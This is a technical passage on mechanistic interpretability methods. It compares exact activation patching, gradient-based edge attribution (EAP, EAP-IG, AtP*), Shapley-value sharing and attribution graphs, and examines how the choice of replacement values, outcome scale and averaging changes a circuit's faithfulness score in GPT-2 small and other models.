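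The comparison also measures how much of the compensation comes from particular heads. When Gong and colleagues removed the three name movers and let everything else respond, the logit difference on their prompts fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. Freezing the eight backups at their outputs from the intact model lowered it by a further 0.57, so the backups' response had prevented a drop about twice as large as the 0.28 that remained.

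Layer normalisation seems to play a small part in these cases. When Gong and colleagues repeated their measurements with its scaling factors fixed at their original values, about 80% of the growth in the backups' effects remained. Ahmad and colleagues estimate that layer normalisation explains at most 4.5% of the responses they checked.

Freezing can't show whether the backups had been dormant or had been responding all along, because preventing the response would make the damage worse in either case. Gong and colleagues found that the response grows as they remove more name movers, which fits either a proportional response or several heads switching on at different points. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports a more specific test on heads that retrieve information from earlier in the text. Fully ablating these heads increased the contributions of selected backup heads, but removing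 only what they sent directly to selected later heads did not. If the backups responded only to a missing direct input, both interventions should have produced a response. The signal probably reaches them through other components, and a researcher who freezes those components could miss it.

The right experiment depends on the claim. To predict what deleting a head will do, we have to let the rest of the model respond. To measure how much a head contributes directly to the answer in normal operation, we should freeze the rest of the model.

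### Reporting, sharing out or searching

There are several ways to deal with interactions among many mediators. Each requires a different assumption, and the costs differ enormously. For all 144 heads of GPT-2 small, the number of patched runs on each pair of prompts is roughly:

| Approach | Patched runs | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Report all single effects and pairs | 10,440 | larger groups add little |
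| Share out interactions exactly, by Shapley values | 2 × 10⁴³ | members of a group deserve equal credit |
| Estimate Shapley values from random orders | 144 per order | equal credit, and enough orders |
| Search for substitutes for the three name movers | 284 | the researcher already knows the main group |

Vaidyanathan and colleagues follow Ikram and VanderWeele in reporting interactions separately. This keeps the most detail, because a reader can see whether two heads are substitutes or depend on each other. Reporting only pairwise interactions can miss effects when there are three or more substitutes, as in the example where the entire effect was in the three-way interaction.

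Treating a whole group as one mediator takes less computation. Zhou and Wodtke define direct and indirect effects for a set of mediators taken together, so the effect doesn't have to be divided among them. For the name movers, this would need only two patched runs. The result is useful if the group is a meaningful unit, but it doesn't show which member matters.

**Sharing interactions out.** Daniel and colleagues point out that choosing between pure and total effects amounts to assigning the interaction to one side or the other, and that the choice is often somewhat arbitrary. Shapley values, which come from game theory, replace this choice with an average. We ablate the components one at a time in some order, record how much each adds to the damage, and average over all possible orders:

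φ(i) = average of [E(P and i) − E(P)],

where P is the set of components that come before i. *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness* (2026) uses this formula to divide a classifier's prediction among features taken from attention heads. Applied to mediators, it would split each cross-interaction equally among the components involved.

In the model Y = 2B + 3M + 4BM, ablating M first lowers Y by 7 and ablating it second lowers Y by 3, so M's share is the average, 5. B's share is the average of 6 and 2, which is 4, and the two shares add up to the total effect of 9. For a single mediator and its bypass, the Shapley value is always the average of the noising and denoising effects. Head 9.9 would have a Shapley value of 1.43 and head 5.5 a value of 0.55, so neither would be overlooked.

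The method also works for paths. In the earlier example with two mediators in sequence, the effect through M₁ alone was 0, 1 or 2, depending on the order in which we switched the paths. Its average over all 24 orders is 1. The average is also 1 for the direct path, and it is ½ for each of the two paths through M₂.

These shares always add up to the total effect, but they don't show how the components interact. If two components together are worth 4 logits and play equal parts, each receives 2 whether both are necessary, either is sufficient or their effects sum. Ablating one of them would lose 4 logits in the first case, 0 in the second and 2 in the third, so a researcher who wants to predict that loss needs the separate effects that went into the average.

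Wang and colleagues proposed that if a circuit is complete, removing any subset of its heads should have the same effect in the circuit as in the full model. They could not check every subset, so they tried random subsets, whole functional groups and a greedy search that added one head at a time to maximize the discrepancy. The first two methods found only small discrepancies, but the greedy search found some as large as 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The sets it found mixed heads from several groups, so searching only by functional group would have missed them.

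Gong and colleagues search for backup heads by asking which heads become more important after a known group is removed. Their method, conditional co-ablation, measures the effect of ablating each remaining head, once with the known group intact and once with it removed. The difference between the two effects includes every interaction between that head and any part of the group, so they don't need to measure each interaction separately. With the three name movers as the known group, the method ranked a documented backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The best score that used only the intact model did so 67% of the time.

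The 94% probably overstates how well the method would do on an unfamiliar circuit. Wang and colleagues chose the eight backups by their direct effects after the same knockout, so any method that repeats the knockout is more likely to find them. Across twelve further tests involving four mechanisms, the method's ranking agreed only weakly (average rank agreement 0.12) with a separate measure of how much each head repairs. The method also needs the right starting group. When Gong and colleagues replaced the name movers with other sets of three heads that did similar damage, the success rate fell to 40%, somewhat worse than guessing.

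## What does edge attribution estimate?

GPT-2 small has only 144 attention heads, so researchers can patch each one and measure the effect exactly. It has 32,491 connections between components, and larger models have far more. To find out which connections matter, researchers therefore mostly use gradients, which approximate the effect of every patch at once. Some gradient methods approach the exact effect of a patch as we make them more precise, but others approach a different quantity.

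### Patching one edge exactly

An edge runs from a sender to a receiver, a later component that reads the sender's output from the residual stream. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) reports 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small. We can reproduce this count by treating each head's query, key and value as separate receivers, which gives 31,320 edges to these, 1,014 to MLPs and 157 to the logits.

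The receiver's input, x_v, is the sum of the outputs of all earlier components, and an edge patch changes one term of this sum. If the sender's output is z_u on the clean prompt and z'_u on the corrupted prompt, the receiver gets

x_v − z_u + z'_u.

All other components still get z_u, and everything after the receiver recomputes.

In Wang and colleagues' path patching, the output of S-inhibition head 7.3 could reach the query of name mover 9.9 both directly and through the MLPs in layers 7 and 8. Patching only the edge from 7.3 to that query excludes the MLP routes, because they consist of other edges. But like path patching, this edge patch still covers many paths, about 10¹³ if we ignore token positions.

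The patch measures the path-specific effect along all the paths that run through the edge. In the effect subgraph of Avin, Shpitser and Pearl, we keep the edges that lead to the sender, the patched edge and the edges that lead on from the receiver, and block all others. If the clean prompt is the treatment, noising gives the total effect and denoising gives the pure effect, just as when we patch a whole component.

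Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, built a search on this operation. Their algorithm, ACDC (automatic circuit discovery), works as follows:

1. Start at the logits and corrupt one incoming edge.
2. Measure how much this increases the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the full model's predictions and the patched model's.
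3. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, leave the edge corrupted for the rest of the search. Otherwise restore it.
4. Repeat for every other edge, moving from later components to earlier ones.

On the Greater-Than task, ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand.

ACDC keeps rejected edges corrupted, so it measures each later edge in a partly corrupted model. The result can therefore depend on the order of the tests, and not only for OR gates. Suppose the model is Y = 2B + 3M + 4BM, and we remove an edge if this lowers Y by less than 6.5. If we test B first, Y falls by 6, so we remove B. Removing M then lowers Y by only the remaining 3, so we remove M too, which leaves no circuit. If we test M first, Y falls by 7, so we keep M and remove only B. Conmy and colleagues report one case in which the order affected their results.

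### Replacing the patch with a gradient

Scoring every edge exactly requires 32,491 patched runs for each pair of prompts, plus the clean and corrupted runs. *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) replaces the patched runs with a linear estimate. Its method, edge attribution patching (EAP), extends Neel Nanda's attribution patching to every edge in the model.

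Let f be the outcome as a function of the receiver's input, with everything else as in the clean run. The exact effect of corrupting the edge is the fall

f(x_v) − f(x_v − z_u + z'_u).

For a small change d in the input, f(x_v + d) is approximately f(x_v) + d · ∇f(x_v), where the gradient ∇f contains the slope of f in each coordinate. Here d = z'_u − z_u, which gives

fall in Y ≈ (z_u − z'_u) · ∇f(x_v).

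The first factor depends only on the sender and the second only on the receiver. Two forward passes, one on each prompt, give the first factor for every sender, and one backward pass on the clean prompt gives the second for every receiver. EAP therefore needs three passes, while exact patching needs more than 32,000.

ACDC tests each edge once, so the number of passes grows roughly with the square of the number of components, not exponentially as Syed and colleagues say. The count of three passes for EAP leaves out the computation needed to multiply the two factors for every edge at every token position. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, calculate that in Pythia 2.8B these multiplications already take more computation than the factors themselves.

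The estimates can be poor. On a small model that completes the documentation of Python functions, Syed and colleagues found that EAP's scores explained only 27% of the variation in the exact scores. Yet on two of three tasks, EAP was better than ACDC at recovering circuits that researchers had found by hand. To recover a circuit, a method only has to rank the circuit's edges above the others, so it can succeed with badly scaled scores. Syed and colleagues also acknowledge that the hand-found circuits are an imperfect standard. They found that running ACDC on the edges EAP had kept worked better than EAP alone.

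### A linear estimate can still contain interaction

In the model Y = 2B + 3M + 4BM, B and M each have a single edge to Y, so patching the edge is the same as patching the component. The slope of Y with respect to M is 3 + 4B, which is 7 on the clean prompt, where B is 1, and 3 on the corrupted prompt, where B is 0. M changes by 1 between the prompts, so its score is 7 with the clean gradient and 3 with the corrupted gradient.

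These linear estimates exactly equal the total and pure indirect effects of M because Y is linear in M when B is fixed. The clean gradient still includes the whole interaction of 4, because we measured it with B at its clean value. Using a linear approximation therefore does not mean assuming there is no interaction.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, derive what the approximation does omit. If δ is the change in the patched activation, the leading error is

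½ δᵀ H δ,

where H is the Hessian of the outcome with respect to that activation. The mediated interaction, in the formula of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, is δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B. Both expressions measure curvature, but in the error term the component's own change appears twice, while the interaction combines its change with that of the bypass. In our model, the error is 0 and the interaction is 4.

A zero gradient can also be correct. Let Y = min(1, B + M), which is an OR gate. On the clean prompt, B + M is 2, so Y is on the flat part of the function and both gradients are zero. The exact effect of noising either component alone is also zero, so a better approximation would not reveal these components to a researcher who noises one at a time. On the corrupted prompt, the gradient for each component is 1, which again equals the exact pure effect.

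The function Y = min(1, 2M), by contrast, has no second route. Its clean gradient is also zero, but corrupting M lowers Y from 1 to 0, so here the approximation fails.

### Averaging gradients between two prompts

Hanna and colleagues address zero gradients by averaging over several points between the prompts. Their method, EAP-IG, borrows from integrated gradients, a technique for measuring how much each part of an input matters. It blends the token embeddings of the clean prompt, e, with those of the corrupted prompt, e', and scores an edge as

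(z_u − z'_u) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇f at the input e' + (k/m)(e − e'),

where k runs from 1 to m. The blended inputs don't correspond to any text, but the model can still process them. With m = 1, the only input is the clean prompt and the method is the same as EAP. Hanna and colleagues used five steps.

In our model, B and M both move from 0 to 1. If t is the fraction of the distance covered, the slope for M is 3 + 4t, which averages 5, and the slope for B is 2 + 4t, which averages 4. These scores add up to the total effect of 9 because, at every point, the change in Y is the sum of the changes due to B and to M. Here they split the interaction equally, as Shapley values do, but integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. For Y = BM², the averages are 1/3 for B and 2/3 for M, while each has a Shapley value of 1/2.

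Other methods interpolate a single activation while the prompt stays clean. Hanna and colleagues describe one such variant, by Marks and colleagues. When M moves from 0 to 1 and B stays at 1, the slope is always 7, so its average is 7. Integrating a function's slope gives the change in the function, so averaging the slope over enough points gives the exact effect of noising the component, even when the outcome is not linear in M.

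| Where we take the gradient | M and B in 2B + 3M + 4BM | Sum | M and B in min(1, B + M) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean prompt | 7 and 6 | 13 | 0 and 0 | 0 |
| Corrupted prompt | 3 and 2 | 5 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Average as the input moves | 5 and 4 | 9 | ½ and ½ | 1 |
| Average as one activation moves | 7 and 6 | 13 | 0 and 0 | 0 |

The two kinds of interpolation therefore measure different things. If either of two components is sufficient on its own, interpolating the input detects both, but interpolating one activation, like an exact noising patch, detects neither.

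Implementations only approximate these averages. The five steps of EAP-IG include the clean prompt but not the corrupted one, so M would score 5.4 instead of 5. EAP-IG also multiplies the average gradient by the full change in the sender's output, as if that output changed linearly with the input. Suppose M = A and B = A², which leaves their values on both prompts unchanged. Even with infinitely many steps, M now scores 4.33 and B scores 4, so the sum is 8.33 instead of 9.

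When a researcher interpolates activations, changing one component changes all later ones, so each layer has to be treated separately and the compute required grows with the depth of the model. Components in the same layer can share a run, but if they are interpolated together, their scores include only part of their interaction. For example, if B and M were heads in one layer, M would score 5 again. There is a further discrepancy for edges, because the formula interpolates the sender's whole output and not just what one receiver gets.

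Hanna and colleagues compared EAP and EAP-IG with exact edge patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. On every task, EAP-IG's scores had a correlation above 0.8 with the exact scores, and EAP's correlation was lower. But EAP-IG's errors were not consistently smaller, and EAP came closer to the exact ranking of all edges. EAP-IG matched that ranking better only among roughly the top 50 edges. These mixed results are unsurprising, since EAP-IG's averaging over inputs doesn't converge on the effect of patching one edge in the clean run.

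A simpler method averages the gradients on the clean and corrupted prompts. This gives M a score of 5 in our model, halfway between its total and pure effects. The method produced circuits about as good as those of EAP-IG on five of the six tasks, with only two backward passes.

Another practical advantage of EAP-IG is that it works with the KL divergence. On the clean prompt, the divergence between the model's predictions and themselves is zero, its minimum, so all its gradients are zero and EAP scores every edge zero. EAP-IG avoids this problem by using blended inputs, where the gradients are not zero.

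### Saturated attention and cancelling paths

Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, studied attribution patching for single components. By their count, Chinchilla 70B has 2.7 billion neurons on a 1,024-token prompt when each neuron is counted separately at each token position. They use gradients to shortlist components, then check the shortlist with exact patches. An overestimate therefore adds only one unnecessary check, but an underestimate can keep an important component off the shortlist, so that it is never checked. Their improved method, AtP*, addresses two causes of underestimates.

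Edge attribution can greatly underestimate an effect when attention is saturated. If only one key changes, the head's attention to that position is an S-shaped function of its query-key score relative to the other positions, nearly flat at both ends. Suppose this relative score falls from 6 on the clean prompt to −6 on the corrupted one, so the attention weight falls from 0.998 to 0.002. The slope at 6 is only 0.0025, so the gradient predicts a fall of 12 × 0.0025 = 0.03, about 3% of the true change.

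AtP* recomputes the attention weights with the corrupted query or key and uses the gradient only for the computation after that. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. On a prompt about cities and countries in Pythia-12B, this step accounted for most of the improvement for attention components. It also works for edges into queries and keys, but the extra computation then grows with the length of the prompt.

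The other cause is cancellation between a component's direct and indirect effects. Suppose its direct effect on the outcome is 10 and its indirect effect through a later layer is −9.5, so its overall effect is 0.5. If the gradient gets the direct effect right but overestimates the size of the indirect effect by 5%, the overall estimate is 10 − 9.975 = 0.025, which is 20 times too small.

AtP* reduces this problem with GradDrop, which repeats the backward pass once for each layer, each time zeroing the gradient through that layer's contribution, and averages the absolute values of the results. Each pass estimates a path-specific effect that excludes the paths through one layer. In the example, dropping the later layer leaves the direct effect of 10. For a 12-layer model, the averaged score would be about 0.93, which is inaccurate as an estimate of 0.5 but would be large enough to shortlist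 the component.

Kramár and colleagues report three large neuron effects that attribution patching missed and GradDrop recovered. Two of these neurons had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their overall effects, which is consistent with direct and indirect effects cancelling. The third had no direct effect, so this kind of cancellation can't explain it. Cancellation also depends on the prompt, and GradDrop helped less when they averaged over many prompts. They don't recommend GradDrop for edges, where the cancelling paths already appear as separate edges and the extra backward passes take a lot of compute.

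Zhang and Wang propose a more general check. They divide the size of the second-order error, ½ δᵀHδ, by the size of the gradient estimate. A ratio near 1 means the error could be as large as the estimate. Computing the error term takes one extra backward pass, and adding it to the estimate gives a corrected score.

In the attention example the ratio is about 6, so the check would flag the estimate as unreliable. But the correction only raises the predicted fall from 0.03 to 0.21, while the true fall is almost 1. For large changes like this, Zhang and Wang divide the patch into several steps and correct each one.

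They argue that most of the error comes from the network after the patched component rather than from the component's own nonlinearity, and they criticise AtP* for correcting only the latter. In three models, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times that of a neuron's activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated. This is good evidence about MLP neurons, but it doesn't contradict the finding of Kramár and colleagues that the nearest nonlinearity causes many of the largest errors for queries and keys.

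### Attribution graphs

Anthropic's circuit-tracing work (2025) also scores edges, but it uses one prompt instead of comparing two. The researchers replace the model's MLPs with a larger set of units called features, which are easier to interpret than neurons because each is active on relatively few inputs. They then freeze the attention patterns and normalisation scaling factors at their values from the model's run on the prompt. With these frozen, each feature's input is a weighted sum of earlier features' activations, plus some constant and error terms. The score of an edge is the sending feature's activation multiplied by its weight in the receiving feature's sum.

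An edge in an attribution graph is a linear direct effect. It equals the fall in the receiver's input when we set the sender to zero and hold the attention patterns, scaling factors and all features in between fixed. The value is exact under those conditions. An edge patch between two prompts sets the sender to its value on a corrupted prompt instead of zero, so even a perfect edge score would differ from the patch's effect.

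Because attention is frozen, the graph leaves out any effect that a feature has by changing where heads attend. Suppose a head's output is Y = WV, where W is its attention weight and V is the value it reads, and W and V both go from 0 to 1. Setting either one back to 0 lowers Y by 1. If we freeze W at 1, the edge from V gets credit for the whole interaction, a score of 1, and whatever determined W gets 0.

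In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads matter mainly because they change the name movers' queries. A graph with frozen attention could show information about "Mary" passing through the name movers, but not why they attend to "Mary" rather than "John". It would also omit any effect a component has through layer normalisation.

### Comparisons with exact patching

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, compared methods for locating circuits on several tasks and models. They used each method's scores to build circuits of different sizes and measured the average gap between the circuits' performance and the full model's, so lower is better. For a model trained to contain a known circuit, they instead measured how often an edge from the circuit outranks one from outside it. They could run exact edge patching in only four settings:

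| Method | IOI, GPT-2 small (gap) | IOI, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (gap) | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 0.5B (gap) | Known circuit (share ranked correctly) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.44 |
| Exact edge patching | 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| EAP | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, input interpolation | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, activation interpolation | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.81 |

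Exact patching comes first only on GPT-2 small, and by a narrow margin. In the other three settings, every approximation beats it. In MIB, Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: they ran exact patching on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effect of corrupting one edge may not predict the effect of corrupting many.

The second reason is sound in general, but it can't explain the whole difference, because EAP and activation interpolation also estimate the effect of one change in an otherwise clean run, and they score much better. The smaller number of examples may account for the results on Qwen. It explains the 0.28 on the known circuit less convincingly, because too little data would normally give a score near 0.5, and 0.28 means that the circuit's edges tended to rank below the others.

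More elaborate approximations are not always better. Input interpolation has the best results on average, but on difficult science questions in Llama-3.1 8B, plain EAP had the smallest gap, at 0.18, compared with 0.22 for input interpolation and 0.37 for activation interpolation. No exact scores exist for this setting, because patching every edge of a model that size would have taken too much compute.

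MIB tests whether scores lead to a good circuit, not whether they match the effects of patches. Zhang and Wang tested the match directly for individual components, in models with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their five-step correction reduced the error of attribution patching by up to 82% in Llama-3.1 8B. In smaller models, it was at least as accurate as integrated gradients and used less compute. They estimate that integrated gradients would take about 25 GPU-days per task in models with 8 billion parameters or more.

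Later entries to MIB moved further from estimating a single effect. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025), which reports on a competition based on the benchmark, combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions worked particularly well for locating circuits. If we average the scores from a clean gradient and from input interpolation, M scores 6 in our model, which doesn't match its total effect of 7, its pure effect of 3 or its equal share of 5. Such a score may select an excellent circuit, but it doesn't predict how patching M would change the outcome.

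## What does a circuit's faithfulness score measure, and which choices change it?

After finding a circuit, researchers test whether it can produce the behaviour without the rest of the model. They run the model on the clean prompt, replace the activations outside the circuit, and compare the outcome with the full model's. The circuit's faithfulness is how closely the two match. Wang and colleagues reported a score of 87% for the IOI circuit.

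Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated this test with small changes to the procedure, and some versions gave the same circuit a score well above 100%. They also compared the procedures of seven earlier studies and found that no two were the same. Many of these differences change what the score estimates, even though it is still called faithfulness.

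### Faithfulness as a proportion mediated

Suppose that a circuit is a set of edges, and that every other edge carries its value from the corrupted run. This is exactly the rewritten model that Avin and colleagues use to define a path-specific effect, with the circuit as the effect subgraph and the corrupted prompt as the baseline. If Y_C is the outcome of this run on the clean prompt, the path-specific effect along the circuit is Y_C − Y(a'). Dividing by the total effect gives the normalised faithfulness:

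faithfulness = [Y_C − Y(a')] / [Y(a) − Y(a')].

Epidemiologists call the share of a total effect that passes through a mediator the proportion mediated. Faithfulness is the proportion mediated when the mediator is the whole circuit and the effect through it is the pure indirect effect.

In the model Y = 2B + 3M + 4BM, the circuit through M scores 3/9 and the circuit through B scores 2/9. The remaining 4/9 is the mediated interaction. A low score can therefore mean that other paths produce the behaviour independently, or that the circuit's effect depends on those paths being active. For example, the circuit through M would also score 3/9 if the outcome were 6B + 3M, where B's effect doesn't depend on M, or 3M + 6BM, where B has no effect without M.

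Vaidvanathan and colleagues write faithfulness as the difference Y(a) − Y_C, so a perfect score is 0. The circuit through M scores 9 − 3 = 6, which is the total effect along the paths outside the circuit. B alone contributes 2 of these points and the interaction contributes the other 4, so this version counts all the interaction against the circuit.

Researchers also run the test in the other direction, by restoring the circuit's clean activations in a corrupted run. Both directions give 3 for M, but they differ if a component in the circuit depends on components outside it. For example, a circuit might contain only the edge to the logits from the imaginary neuron that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". Restoring the neuron's clean output produces "Prize", so the circuit scores 1. If we instead run the clean prompt and corrupt every other edge, the neuron never receives the two words,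 and the circuit scores 0. Miller and colleagues note that restoring activations lets the clean signal reach the circuit through edges outside it.

### Scores above 1 and below 0

A circuit scores above 1 if the paths it omits lower the outcome on balance. Suppose a name mover adds 4 to the logit difference, a negative name mover subtracts 1, and the two don't interact. The total effect is 3, so the name mover alone scores 4/3 and the negative name mover alone scores −1/3.

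Both kinds of score can hide large interactions. In the IOI knockouts of Vaidvanathan and colleagues, the total effect was 3.68. Ablating the heads outside the circuit lowered the metric by 1.44, and ablating the circuit lowered it by 4.75. The circuit's normalised faithfulness is 1 − 1.44/3.68 = 0.61. The other 118 heads, treated as a circuit, score 1 − 4.75/3.68 = −0.29. These scores sum to 0.32, and the remaining 0.68 of the normalised total effect is interaction between the two sets, which is more than the circuit's own score.

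Wang and colleagues, and later Miller and colleagues, divide the circuit's logit difference by the full model's without first subtracting the corrupted run's from each. This makes little difference when the corrupted prompt contains unrelated names, because the model's logit difference on that prompt should be close to zero. It matters more when the corrupted prompt swaps the names. If the full model's logit difference is 3.5 on the clean prompt and −3.5 on the corrupted one, a circuit with a logit difference of 0 scores 0% by their formula and 50% with the subtraction.

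### What replaces the missing activations

Researchers don't always take the replacement from a corrupted prompt. Some use zero, the average activation over many prompts, or an activation from a randomly chosen prompt. If we run the example model on the clean prompt and replace only M, the results are:

| Replacement for M | Outcome | Fall from 9 | Related effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its value on the corrupted prompt, 0 | 2 | 7 | natural |
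| Its average over the two prompts, 0.5 | 5.5 | 3.5 | controlled |
| Its value on one of the two prompts, chosen at random | 2 or 9, on average 5.5 | 3.5 on average | interventional |

In the first row, M takes the value it would naturally have on another input, and the fall is the total indirect effect. In the second, the researcher fixes M at a chosen number, 0.5, as in a controlled direct effect. The controlled direct effect at m = 0.5 is 4, the difference between this row's outcome of 5.5 and the outcome of 1.5 on the corrupted prompt with M also fixed at 0.5. The second row's fall of 3.5 is neither the pure indirect effect of 3 nor the total indirect effect of 7. Vaidvanathan and colleagues make the general point that mean ablation defines no pure effect and no interaction, because no input produces the average activation.

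Zero ablation also fixes the mediator. Zero is M's corrupted value here only because of how the model encodes its information. Suppose M were 1 on the corrupted prompt and 2 on the clean one, and the outcome were 2B + 3(M − 1) + 4B(M − 1). The model would give the same outcomes as before on both prompts, but setting M to zero on the clean prompt would lower the outcome by 14.

VanderWeele, Vansteelandt and Robins (2014) studied the third kind of replacement in people. In an interventional effect, each person gets a mediator value drawn at random from the values in a group, such as people at baseline, instead of the value they would have had. The definition therefore involves no cross-world outcome. Averaging over random draws gives the average outcome, whereas mean ablation gives the outcome at the average activation. The two methods agree in the table only because Y is linear in M when B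 is fixed. If the outcome were M², random draws would give ½ on average and mean ablation would give ¼.

In a language model, the same experiment can measure both natural and interventional effects. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues paired each text in their induction experiment with another text chosen at random. Each pair gives a natural effect relative to the randomly chosen text, and the average over random pairs is an interventional effect. If the corruption swaps the two names in a prompt, each prompt has only one partner, so there is no random draw.

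The replacement also changes how well a circuit with no edges performs. With B and M both at 0.5, the example model's outcome is 3.5, so an empty circuit reaches more than a third of the full outcome of 9. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in a circuit from Pythia 2.8B that recalls which of three sports an athlete plays. When they replaced every activation with its mean, the model was right about a third of the time, no better than guessing. When they took the activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport, the model was never right, because the replacements carried evidence for a wrong answer.

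On IOI, Miller and colleagues got lower faithfulness scores when they ablated with activations from individual corrupted prompts than when they used mean activations. The difference was statistically significant when they ablated nodes but not edges. With means, the score rose steadily as they averaged over more prompts. Wang and colleagues had used about seven prompts per sentence template.

The choice of replacement value can determine which circuit is correct. One compiled Tracr model computes, at each position, the share of characters so far that are "x". One of its edges carries only information about position, which is the same on every prompt. Setting this edge to zero therefore breaks the program, but replacing its value with one from another prompt changes nothing. Conmy and colleagues counted the edge as part of the true circuit, but the three search algorithms they tested used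 activations from other prompts as replacements. The algorithms therefore appeared to miss part of the circuit. Miller and colleagues removed such edges from the true circuits of this program and one other, and adapted two of the algorithms to work on edges. All three algorithms then recovered both circuits perfectly.

### The outcome scale

Interaction is a departure from addition, so it depends on the scale of the outcome. Suppose a model chooses between two answers, its logit difference is 0 on the corrupted prompt, and two components each add 2 to it on the clean prompt. A circuit that contains one of them gets these scores:

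| Outcome | Corrupted prompt | One component | Full model | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit difference | 0 | 2 | 4 | 50% |
| Ratio of the two probabilities | 1 | 7.4 | 54.6 | 12% |
| Probability of the correct answer | 0.50 | 0.88 | 0.98 | 79% |
| KL divergence from the full model | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0 | 88% |

The model's computation is the same in every row, but the interaction between the components depends on the scale. On the logit scale they don't interact, and each accounts for half of the effect. On the ratio scale their scores add up to 24%, so there is a large positive interaction. On the probability scale they add up to 158%, so the interaction is negative.

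Unlike the other outcomes, KL divergence rises whether the circuit favors the correct answer more or less strongly than the full model does. A circuit that leaves out a negative name mover can exceed 100% on the logit difference, but it scores below 100% on KL divergence because its predictions differ from the full model's. KL divergence also includes changes in the probability of tokens other than the two names that the logit difference compares.

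Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues warn about another scale, the model's loss on the correct answer. If a model is usually right and very confident, a corrupted prompt makes it confidently wrong, and the loss becomes very large. Dividing by such a large total effect can give even a poor hypothesis a score close to 100%. They suggest dividing instead by the loss of a model that gives every answer the same probability, or one that predicts each answer according to its overall frequency.

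### Averaging over prompts

Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing the circuit's average by the full model's. Miller and colleagues found that computing a percentage for each prompt and then averaging gives substantially higher scores. For example, if the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1, the ratio of the averages is 2/2.25, or 89%. The individual scores are 75% and 200%, which average 138%. Averaging the percentages gives more weight to prompts on which the full model barely prefers the right answer, and Miller and colleagues found individual scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

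Even without these outliers, scores for the middle half of the prompts spanned up to 50 percentage points. Scores were also consistently higher for one order of the two names than for the other. An average of 87% can therefore come from a circuit that overshoots on many prompts and falls short on many others.

We must also choose whether to average over prompts before or after taking absolute values. Changes in opposite directions on different prompts cancel only if we average first. This can be useful, as an example from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues shows. A researcher who wants to know how a model decides which of two animals is bigger may not care that some component favours the more common animal name. She can add matching prompts that ask which animal is smaller, and average first. The component helps on one prompt and hurts on the other, so its effects cancel. However, errors in the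 circuit's own computation can cancel in the same way, and Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues point out that the faithfulness score of Wang and colleagues has this weakness.

### Nodes, edges and token positions

The IOI circuit is a set of edges, but Wang and colleagues tested it by ablating nodes. Their test leaves every connection between two heads in the circuit intact, including connections that aren't part of the circuit. When Miller and colleagues ablated every edge outside the circuit, the scores rose substantially. With the token positions Wang and colleagues specified, the median score was well over 100%, although Miller and colleagues consider this version the best representation of the original hypothesis. If the only difference is that the node test leaves extra edges clean, those edges must lower the logit difference on balance.

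The two tests choose different effect subgraphs and so measure different path-specific effects. Whether a test distinguishes token positions also changes the subgraph, because a head at one position is a different variable from the same head at another. Ignoring the specified positions lowered the scores of the IOI circuit but raised those of a circuit that completes the documentation of Python functions. Miller and colleagues infer that the Python circuit performs significant computation at positions that its description leaves out.

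The amount of interaction depends on how finely the graph is divided into nodes. If we treat B and M as a single node, that node scores 9/9 and no interaction remains. If we split it into two, the nodes score 3/9 and 2/9, and the interaction is 4/9. In Wang and colleagues' graph of attention heads, interactions inside the MLPs count as part of the connections between heads.

We can also split a single activation, as Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues suggest, into its average over the dataset and the remainder. The average is the same for every prompt, so swapping it between prompts has no effect, and this part is unimportant by definition. Zero ablation removes both parts. This difference caused the disagreement about the compiled program, where the information about position was constant.

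### Testing whether a circuit deserves the name

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) turned the informal idea of a circuit into criteria they could test statistically: how well the circuit preserves the model's behaviour, how far the behaviour is confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contains anything unnecessary. They tested six published circuits. The synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into a model by hand, met the criteria, while those discovered in trained transformers met them to varying degrees.

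A faithfulness score mainly addresses the first criterion. To test the second, researchers do the opposite experiment, removing the circuit and measuring how much of the behaviour survives. Interaction complicates this experiment too. According to Vaidvanathan and colleagues, Shi and colleagues found that knocking out the edges of the IOI circuit did more damage than knocking out the whole model. We can't interpret such a result as the circuit's share of the behaviour, since that share would exceed 100%.

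### Does another sample of prompts give the same circuit?

Changing the replacement value or the outcome scale changes the estimand, while changing the sample of prompts can change only the estimate. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard) studies both kinds of change in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2 1B, on the IOI, Greater-Than and subject-verb agreement tasks.

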